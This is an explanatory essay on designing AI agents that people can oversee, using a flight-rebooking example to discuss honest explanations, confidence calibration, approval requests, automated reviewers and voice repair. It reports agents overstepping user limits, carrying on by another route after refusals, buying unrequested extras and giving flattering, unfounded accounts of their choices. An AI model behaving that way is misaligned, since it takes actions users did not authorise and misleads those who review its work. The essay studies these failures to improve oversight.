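> "I removed fares above $300 and sorted the rest by price. The 6:40 came first at $284, and tonight's flight from the other airport came second at $296. I didn't consider the risk of losing your hotel room. If you wanted to be sure of keeping it, tonight's flight was probably the better choice."

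The first two sentences describe steps that the log can confirm. The rest concedes that a recorded cause is not necessarily a good justification. A worse answer would be more flattering:

> "I know how much you value a good night's sleep, so I chose the flight that was best for you overall."

The traveller can't check any of this. The agent may have based the sentence about sleep on an old email or made it up, and it wrote "best overall" although it had compared only prices.

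### Full records and understandable accounts

The better answer suits the traveller but would give too little detail to an engineer investigating a fault. Naik and colleagues found this conflict in interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who build multi-agent systems and use them in their own work. One wanted to see what information each agent had when it made a decision, because an error could arise at that point. Another thought that developers need such detail to isolate bugs, while users are better served by a clear account of how the system works and its pros and cons. Others wanted to trace an answer back through the data behind it, so that an auditor could look for violations.

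Naik and colleagues conclude that these needs can conflict. The detail developers want may overwhelm or confuse users, and a version simple enough for users may leave out what an audit requires. Their participants were builders who described what they thought users needed, so the interviews are better evidence of the conflict than of how much detail users can handle.

A company needs to keep the log of what its agents did as well as the explanation it showed the user. Suppose an agent makes a traveller's $284 payment twice. The traveller needs to know that this happened and whether they will get the second payment back. The engineer needs to know which agent repeated the payment and whether it had seen the first confirmation. An auditor needs to know what the traveller had authorised. All three accounts should come from the same log. If the company keeps only the explanation it showed the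 traveller, the engineer will have to ask the agent why it paid twice, and the agent may give a plausible reason that has nothing to do with the fault.

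## Matching trust to reliability

Even with an accurate log and an honest explanation, the traveller has to decide whether to check the agent's work. Checking the 6:40 booking means comparing its details with the airline's site. Doing this for every task would use up much of the time the agent saves, but without any checks the traveller would have to deal with the consequences of every mistake. Ideally, people would check only the tasks the agent has probably got wrong.

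### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022) write in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration* that designers of conversational agents often assume more trust is better. But designers can raise trust without making an agent more reliable. In one study they cite, people were more willing to share banking details with an agent that had features such as a human-sounding name. Trust also tends to grow as people get used to a system. Dubiel and colleagues therefore want agents to be able to lower trust when people have too much of it.

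In one of the paper's invented dialogues, a man flying to Helsinki asks whether there are any cheaper flights. The agent hesitates audibly, then says there may be, because it can't see every provider's prices. The hesitation is meant to signal uncertainty, but the reason is more useful because the man can act on it by checking the other providers. The paper does not test its suggestions.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with an agent's work, such as accepting, checking or redoing a booking. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a traveller who doubts the agent may still tap "approve" because the queue is moving.

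Reliance is appropriate when people accept the agent's correct work and reject its wrong work, which takes two rates to measure:

correct work accepted = correct results the user accepts ÷ all correct results

wrong work rejected = wrong results the user rejects ÷ all wrong results

Overreliance lowers the rate at which users reject an agent's wrong actions, and underreliance lowers the rate at which they accept its correct ones. A single figure for how often users decide correctly can hide either problem. For example, if an agent's bookings are right 95% of the time, a user who approves all of them makes the right decision 95% of the time but never rejects a wrong booking.

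### Calibration error

An agent could help by stating how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 95% of the tasks on which it is "95% sure" turn out right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, sort tasks into groups with similar stated confidence and compare that confidence with the results. Their score is one minus the calibration error, which they calculate like this:

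calibration error = sum over all groups of (tasks in the group ÷ all tasks) × |share of the group that succeeded − average stated confidence|

If an agent says it is "99% sure" about every booking and is right 95% of the time, all the bookings fall into one confidence group, and the calibration error is |0.95 − 0.99| = 0.04.

A signal can have no calibration error and still not be useful. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always says "95% sure" has no calibration error, but the traveller can't tell which bookings to check. The agent's confidence also needs to be higher when it succeeds than when it fails, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. They measure it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

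### What a misleading signal costs

Suppose an agent gets 95% of bookings right, each error costs $200, and checking a booking takes $3 worth of the traveller's time. Never checking costs an average of 0.05 × $200 = $10 per booking, while always checking costs $3 per booking if the checks catch every error.

Now suppose the agent can mark the 20% of tasks on which it is only 79% reliable. It is 99% reliable on the rest, so it is still right 95% of the time overall. Checking only the marked tasks costs:

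(0.20 × $3) + (0.80 × 0.01 × $200) = $0.60 + $1.60 = $2.20

Real checks miss some errors. If they catch 80% of errors, the missed ones add $1.68 to the cost of checking marked tasks and $2 to the cost of checking every task.

| What the traveller checks | Cost per task if checks catch every error | Cost per task if checks catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Every task | $3.00 | $5.00 |
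| Only the tasks the agent marks | $2.20 | $3.88 |

If a $3 check catches every error, it is worth making when the chance of a $200 error is above 1.5%, because 0.015 × $200 = $3. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time but says "99% sure" every time. A traveller who believes it expects errors in only 1% of tasks, so never checks and loses an average of $10 a task, even though the agent's stated confidence is only four points too high. If the agent had said "95% sure" every time, the traveller would have checked every task and paid $3 for each.

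The false "99% sure" therefore adds $7 a task, while accurate marking saves only 80 cents compared with checking everything. An agent that marks a fifth of its tasks has to include at least 76% of its errors among them to match the cost of always checking. The agent in the example includes 84%. If it marked tasks at random, the traveller would pay $8.60.

These results depend on the invented prices. If an error cost only $40, never checking would cost $2 a task, less than always checking. Checking only the marked tasks would be cheaper still, at 92 cents.

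### Confidence scores and highlighted words

The calculation assumes that people notice the agent's signals and respond sensibly. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this assumption in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*. They divided 160 online workers among ten versions of a question-answering system, each showing ten short answers. Some versions gave good answers, while others gave answers that contained factual errors or covered only one side of an issue or part of the topic. Most versions also showed a source, a confidence score and, where relevant, a note about the answer's limitations. In some of these, the extra information was wrong, so a good answer might have a low confidence score or a source that didn't support it.

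People gave the confidence information lower ratings when the scores were wrong, but they did not reliably notice irrelevant notes about limitations. Flaws in the answers did not significantly change how factual, complete or fair people thought the answers were. Nobody pointed out in their written comments that a source did not support its answer. People may notice when a confidence score clashes with their own impression of an answer, but that impression can be wrong. The study collected only ratings and comments, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on a bad answer.

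Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did record what people decided. They asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight hard medical questions with an AI's help. Four of the AI's answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, and three of the four groups also saw how uncertain the model was:

- **Whole answer:** a bar with one uncertainty score.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
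- **Words:** red highlighting on words that the model had been less likely to choose.

| Group | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82% | 53% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 44% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 49% |
| Words | 88% | 42% |

None of the signals clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They agreed in 73% of cases, against 67% without any signal. Between 62% and 66% of people's final answers were correct in each group, with no significant difference between groups. One possible reason is that a word's probability is a poor measure of whether a claim is true, since a model may split probability between two words that mean the same thing.

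People who saw the diagram clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no signal, and they also searched the web less. But their searches were better targeted, because they searched about half as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. The group with no signal showed no significant difference. This kind of selective checking saves money in the flight example, but here it did not lead to more correct answers.

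Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not adjust the uncertainty scores, even when they were too confident about wrong answers. The model, GPT-4o mini, was also old. The experiment therefore shows the effect of ordinary, flawed signals, and more accurate ones might do better. This is a reason to test whether the scores predict errors before adding a confidence display. A traveller who sees a tidy diagram of the agent's reasoning may not check the airline's site at all.

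### Describing limits in advance

A designer could explain a system's weaknesses before people use it, instead of marking individual answers. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each person judged 15 predictions from an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. For each picture, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

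There were five versions of the introduction. One had no examples, another showed confident predictions, a third showed unconfident ones, and a fourth showed one of each. The fifth also showed one of each, and demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin in it was the same.

Only the demonstration made a fairly dependable difference. It changed people's ratings of individual predictions, compared with the introduction without examples. It did not change their answers to a general questionnaire about trust after the researchers accounted for differences between people, such as how readily they trust AI. Whether people saw good or bad examples made no clear difference.

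The researchers also compared people's trust ratings with how well the AI had performed on the pictures they saw, which came from one of five sets. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between the ratings and the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people picked up on the quality of the predictions. But the AI's performance also differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating every time. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings.

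People did not become better calibrated over the 15 predictions. Only the researchers knew which predictions were right, so participants had little to learn from. A personal agent's user is often in the same position, because a booking can look fine until the traveller reaches the gate. The agent should later report what happened, for example that the airline charged for the suitcase after all, because otherwise the traveller may count the booking as a success.

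The demonstration is easy to adapt for an agent. A travel app could show a new user how "under $300" leads to different flights depending on whether the refund counts. Unlike a general warning that "AI can make mistakes", this would give the user a specific weakness to look for.

### Showing sources

People who open a source can check a claim without relying on the agent's confidence. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question using an AI that cited web pages. They compared four ways of showing the sources: a list that people had to open, cards that appeared when the pointer moved over a citation, a list at the end of each message, and a sidebar with each source next to the text that cited it.

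People saw about 26 citations on average but read little of the sources. With the cards, they opened a source to read about once per session and read for 23 seconds in total. With the list they had to open, they opened a source to read four or five times and read for 69 seconds. They had more reason to look than most users, because the task required them to cite at least four sources.

The sidebar helped most when there were many citations. As the number of citations rose, essays by people who used the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking, while scores for the other designs mostly stayed flat or fell. With few citations, the sidebar seemed to do more harm than good. A language model scored the essays, and the researchers did not plant false claims, so the study can't show whether any design helped people reject wrong information.

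The traveller needs to check only a few facts, and a phone has no room for a sidebar. In He and Liu's study, people who had sources at the end of each message used them much less later in the conversation. It therefore seems sensible to put the link to the airline's baggage rules right after "with your suitcase". The link should open at the relevant line, since few travellers will search a long page of conditions.

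### Displaying a model's internal state

Signals can also come from the numbers inside a model, called activations, rather than from its own estimates, wording or citations. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used activations to measure six traits of a small chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user).

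For each trait, they averaged the activations from responses that showed it and from responses that showed its opposite. The difference between the averages gave a direction, v. They then measured how far the chatbot's state just before each reply, a, pointed in that direction:

trait score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

In the study, 246 people each had two ten-minute chats with a chatbot. Nobody saw the chatbot's scores in the first chat. In the second, one group still saw nothing, another saw a chart of scores calculated before the conversation began, and a third saw a chart that changed with every message. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot on each trait, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the chatbot's average scores.

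People who saw either chart were more accurate than those who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.36). The changing chart improved accuracy more than the fixed one, by a similar amount (d = −0.32). The gains are modest, but they suggest that ordinary users can follow a display of a model's internal state.

People had to match the same kind of scores that the chart displayed, so the study partly tested whether they could read the chart. One participant thought the chatbot was "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, but the replies did read as supportive, and the score could have been wrong. When the researchers tested their scoring on chatbots instructed to show each trait to a set degree, the scores closely matched the instructions, but real conversations are less controlled.

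Users also can't tell from an empathy score whether a fare includes a suitcase. A comparable display for an agent would need an internal signal that predicts wrong bookings, and the company would have to show that the signal works for its own model and tasks.

### How often models guess

Confidence signals matter less if a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge, whose original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the firm announced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

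Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, includes what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. In early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4%.

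Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, with 79% of answers correct, and the highest net score, 67, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It was therefore far from the most cautious model, since it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on somewhat more than half of the 21% of questions that it did not get right.

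A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. Scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

The test covers what models know without looking anything up, whereas an agent can open the airline's site. But if the baggage page fails to load, a model that tends to guess may still assume that the fare includes a suitcase, while a more cautious one would report that it couldn't find out. A developer should test for this directly by blocking the page and counting how often the agent still states a baggage allowance.

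### Measuring reliability instead of asking the agent

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks and ran every task five times. The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. The second, from τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

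One of their twelve measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task:

outcome consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five trials scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate. Consistency was low for every model, so one success is weak evidence that the next trial will succeed. Many models were also sensitive to how the researchers worded a request, but they coped better with simulated tool faults.

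After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On open-ended tasks, then, an agent may correctly estimate that it is right 95% of the time but be unable to pick out the 5% it got wrong, like the agent that says "95% sure" about every booking.

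A company can instead test the agent on many cancelled flights, or check a sample of real bookings, and publish the error rate for that kind of task. Few users could measure this themselves, because it takes about 200 tasks without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile in the flight example.

The record would go out of date if the company switched models, as OpenAI has begun to do for some Dots tasks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for a similar reason. They also say that agents need to be more reliable when nobody reviews their work before it takes effect.

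The experiments on signals also suggest that the agent should make the check itself easy. If tests had shown a 21% error rate for bookings like this one, the agent could say:

> "Please check the baggage before I pay. In tests, about one in five bookings like this had a mistake, most often a missing suitcase. This link opens the airline's baggage line for your fare."

The traveller can see where the figure comes from and which detail to check. This version is less helpful:

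> "I'm 99% confident that this is the best flight for you!"

The company may never have tested that figure, and "best" is too vague for anyone to say later whether the agent was wrong.

### Testing a design

The test should measure the agent's signal first, then what people do with it.

1. Run the agent on tasks with known answers and record its signal each time. Calculate the calibration error and check whether the signal separates successes from failures. If it doesn't, showing it to people is unlikely to help.
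2. Assign people at random to versions with and without the signal. Give them both correct and wrong results, and let them check as they would at home.
3. Keep errors fairly rare. Half of the answers in Villavicencio's experiment were wrong, and people may check less when an agent is nearly always right. One wrong booking in 20 would match the flight example. With 100 people in each group, that gives 100 wrong bookings per group, enough to estimate the share they reject to within about ten percentage points.
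4. Record which results people accept, which they reject, what they check and how long it takes. Report the two reliance rates separately.
5. Work out the cost per task from the errors that people accept, the checks they make and the correct work they redo.
6. Tell people how their bookings turned out and test them again later. An error can change how they treat the agent afterwards.

Suppose users of version A check 10% of bookings and reject 40% of the wrong ones, while users of version B check 35% and reject 80%. Both groups redo correct work equally often, so we can leave out that cost. At the earlier prices, A costs $0.30 in checks and $6 in errors, or $6.30 a task. B costs $1.05 in checks and $2 in errors, or $3.05 a task. Version A may well still get the better trust rating, because its users discover fewer of the agent's mistakes.

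Several of the experiments show that ratings can be misleading. In the study of source displays, ratings of trust, transparency and confidence did not differ significantly between the designs, although people read and cited sources quite differently depending on the design. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have concluded that the layout didn't matter.

People can rate a less transparent design as more useful. Łajewska and colleagues found that people rated answers as most useful when they came without sources, confidence scores or notes on limitations. The researchers suggest that these additions may have cluttered the answers or made people more critical. If people became more critical of bad answers, the lower rating would be a good sign, but we can't tell from the rating alone which explanation is right.

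People's confidence in their own judgement is no better a guide. In the chatbot study, people who never saw a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust also rose. But chatting without a chart had not made people's judgements of the chatbot more accurate. People who saw a chart did not become more confident.

Asking more questions about trust may not help. Ventura and colleagues asked people how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The answers were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, so agreement among them is not independent evidence that a design works. SAGAT-style questions are a better test of what people have understood. Ratings can still show whether people find a warning confusing or tiresome, which matters because people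 may switch off a warning that annoys them even if it is accurate.

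## Asking before acting

An approval request is a pause in which the agent asks a person to allow or refuse a particular action. The traveller needs this pause most just before the agent pays, when correcting a mistake still costs nothing. If the request reads only "Complete your booking?", a traveller who taps "yes" agrees to a payment without seeing the day, the price or the risk to the hotel room.

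*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, no one reviewed the agent's actions before they ran, often because users had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds per session.

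### Asking about every action

If the agent asks every time, nobody has to predict which actions are dangerous, and the person keeps the final say. But people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless.

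In an experiment described in the August post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check.

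For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle approval requests. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How practitioners handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check the file named in the request | 32% |
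| Focus on the command or title | 25% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time. People do try to focus on riskier requests, and 77% said they look harder when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are volunteers describing their own habits, and Anthropic's testers suggest people may catch less than they think. A traveller with the same habits might check the airline and price but miss that the flight leaves tomorrow.

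Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of a lasting preference. Someone who has approved ten emails in a row may want the agent to send emails without asking, or may just have been in a hurry.

### Asking by risk

An agent can ask less often by asking only about actions that could do real harm. Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions into three tiers. Reading and searching go ahead. Edits inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them. A second model checks everything else and blocks what looks dangerous. An agent that books travel could search for fares and draft the hotel email without asking, then ask before it pays.

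The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, far more than the testers did. It did worse in Anthropic's earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It could take a request to "clean up" some work, for instance, as permission to overwrite the work's history. An AI travel agent could make the same mistake by treating "sort out my trip" as consent to book a different hotel.

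Automated review also hides decisions from the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent permission requests and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

### Approving a plan in advance

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, according to Anthropic. A plan also lets the user correct misunderstandings, such as the one about the $300 budget, before the agent does any work.

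A plan can look sensible and still be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out. Three of the plans were flawed. The study scored how well people's trust matched each plan's quality, from 0 to 1. Group averages were 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed plans and 0.75 to 0.97 on the good ones, because many people trusted both. Letting people edit the plans helped with one flawed plan but made the three good ones slightly worse.

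In one task the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried the plan out. At most 6% of people got the right result when they couldn't correct individual steps. Even when they could, only 22% to 23% did. The traveller's plan, "Find a flight, book it, email the hotel", is good but has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify which flight to book.

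The agent therefore has to check again along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for timing these checks, which compares the time a check takes with the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. But the model minimises only time, and the traveller could also lose $200, so the agent should ask before paying even if that slows the task down.

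### Standing rules

Users can also set rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", as OpenAI's Dots already allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people who don't work in software.

In the experiment, 113 people supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the person. The last group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

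| | Ask every time | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests each person saw | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| People who approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| People who approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The group with standing rules let the most unrequested actions through, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules left the decision until the agent asked, and people then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. "Ask" was often a reasonable choice, since a rule like "never spend money" would also have blocked a ride to the airport that the traveller needed. Setting the rules took time, so this group did not reliably save time overall. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

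Some people may have been happy to have insurance they hadn't requested, especially with no real money at stake. The comparison was also not fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. But asking at the right moment was not enough to prevent unrequested actions. The automated reviewer referred all seven to the user, and people still approved them 46% of the time.

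Narrower rules would probably work better, such as "ask before buying a ticket, and never buy extras". The software must also enforce them. Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval", but the Claude chatbot still created an email draft without asking.

### The same facts in two arrangements

Even a careful person can miss a problem that isn't visible in any single request. If the agent asks separately about a $284 flight, $12 insurance and a $25 lounge pass, each price is below a $300 limit, but the total is $321. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the contents break the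 user's instruction.

In one experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, six safe and six unsafe. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but organized them around what approving would do. It highlighted the relevant earlier steps, and one sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that approving would send it to the auditor. The interface did not indicate whether this broke the rule.

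The table includes a Brier score, which measures how well people's confidence matched their results:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Someone who always said "50% sure" would score 0.25.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Brier score |
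|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it by consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The effect on legitimate requests was also uncertain. There was somewhat stronger evidence that people decided faster, by about five seconds.

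Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on how several steps connected, they approved 7 of 30 requests whether they used the log or the new arrangement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

People using agents at home would probably refuse fewer unsafe requests. Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them much more reason to stay suspicious than a traveller whose agent is nearly always right.

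The consequence sentence also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that uses a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's account of them. It detected 89% of the violations in a separate test. When the software blocked whatever the monitor flagged or could not assess, two agents carried out 6 and 7 unsafe actions in 120 runs each, down from 52 and 58. Each also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Software can therefore stop many violations before they reach a person, but nobody has tested whether people notice when the consequence sentence is wrong.

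### Whether models know when to ask

All of this assumes that the agent asks. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models in October on 156 short scenarios. In each one, the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably take this as a request to move files to the bin, but it may need permission to delete them permanently.

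When a written rule settled whether to act or ask, the three models that took this part of the test scored 97% to 100% on balanced accuracy. This measure averages a model's scores on cases where it should act and cases where it should ask.

Without such a rule, the models were much less dependable. They chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the human judges would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most judges would have acted. The judges were three computer-science students who agreed unanimously on only about half of the scenarios, so some of these cases were matters of opinion. Every model was more cautious when an action was irreversible, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is a concern for the hotel email.

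All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the work themselves. In 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally compared how models judged a proposed action with what they did when given the task and simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question to the user. In the tasks, the models had to work out the action themselves and nothing mentioned permission, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Still, a company can't assume that a model which says it would ask before paying will do so. It is safer to have the payment software refuse any charge without a recorded approval.

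The way an agent phrases its question also affects whether it acts on the reply. Replying "yes" led the model to act 97.5% of the time when the question needed only a yes, 65% when it offered an alternative, and 33% when it asked about timing. If an agent asks "Shall I book the 6:40, or would you rather leave tonight?", a "yes" doesn't tell it which option the user wants.

### Asking the traveller to pay

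For the cancelled flight, the agent could combine these approaches. It can search and draft freely, say at the start how it interprets the budget, and ask before paying. It can tell the hotel the new arrival time without asking again, because the traveller has already requested that. It should not buy extras. This combination is an untested suggestion.

A poor request on the phone's screen would be:

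> "Your agent needs permission to complete your booking."
>
> Buttons: "Allow", "Always allow", "Deny"

The traveller can't tell what each option means. "Always allow" might cover a lounge pass next month, and "Deny" could mean "not this flight" or "stop trying to rebook". One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, then saw the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals.

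A better request would be:

> "Pay $284 for a flight tomorrow at 6:40 a.m.?
>
> You asked for a flight 'for under $300'. This is the full price, including one suitcase. You'd land at 9 a.m. tomorrow, so your hotel may give away tonight's room. Canceling the booking would cost $200."
>
> Buttons: "Pay $284", "Show me tonight's flights", "Stop and book nothing"
>
> Links: "Baggage rules", "Hotel's no-show policy"

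The first line gives the day and price, and the button repeats the price, because many people will read little else. The request quotes the traveller's words so that they can compare the flight with what they asked for. Approval covers only this flight at this price. If the fare rises to $291, still under the limit, before the agent pays, the agent should ask again because the traveller might now prefer the $296 flight tonight.

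A spoken request has to be shorter, and the traveller can't look back at the price. This version would be easy to approve by accident:

> "Great news! For $284 I can get you on the 6:40, bag included, and I'll let the hotel know and add some travel insurance. Sound good?"

The price comes first, so the traveller may have forgotten it by the end. The agent never mentions that the flight leaves tomorrow. A casual "yeah" would also approve the insurance, whose price the traveller hasn't heard.

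Suppose instead that the traveller has heard both options and chosen the 6:40. The agent could then say:

> "I haven't paid yet. The flight leaves at 6:40 tomorrow morning. You may lose tonight's hotel room, and canceling the flight would cost you most of the fare. The total is $284, including your suitcase. If you say 'pay 284', I'll book it. If you say 'repeat', I'll read this again."

This takes about 20 seconds. It contains only one price, near the end, which the traveller has to repeat to approve the payment, so the agent won't buy the ticket because of an "mm-hmm" meant for someone else or a "yes" from a nearby conversation. Saying the amount is a little awkward, which would be annoying for small actions but seems reasonable before a payment that costs $200 to undo. If the traveller says nothing, the agent should leave the written request on the phone and not pay.

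## Repairing misunderstandings in conversation

Approving a payment by voice protects the traveller only if the agent has understood the request. Suppose the traveller also needs to move the return flight and says, "Bring me back on the fifteenth." In a noisy terminal, the agent might hear "fifth" or "fiftieth". Researchers call it a breakdown when the agent and the user no longer share an understanding or the agent's action goes wrong. Repair is the exchange in which one of them notices a misunderstanding and they correct it.

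### Where a spoken request can fail

To answer a spoken request, an agent has to notice that someone is speaking to it, recognize the words, interpret them and respond. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) uses these four stages to sort 199 failures reported by 107 voice assistant users. The table applies the same idea to the return flight and adds a row for requests the agent cannot carry out.

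| Failure | With the return flight | What the traveller may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Not heard | The agent stops listening before the traveller mentions the return | Silence, or an answer about the outbound flight only |
| Misheard | The agent hears "fifth" | Nothing, until the agent mentions the date |
| Misunderstood | The agent picks an overnight flight that leaves on the fifteenth, but the traveller meant to be home that day | A plausible flight with the right date |
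| Beyond its abilities | The airline changes return tickets only by phone, and the agent can't call it | A refusal or a vague apology |
| Carried out wrongly | The agent selects the sixteenth on the airline's calendar | "Done", with the wrong date on the ticket |

An assistant's reply sometimes shows why it misunderstood. One user in Baughan's collection asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and got the temperature in Marietta, Georgia. Another said "wake up the twins", the name of a routine that had worked before, and the assistant replied, "Sorry, I don't know that." That user couldn't tell whether the assistant had misheard the words, lost the routine or failed to match them to the routine.

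### What "Sorry, I didn't get that" leaves out

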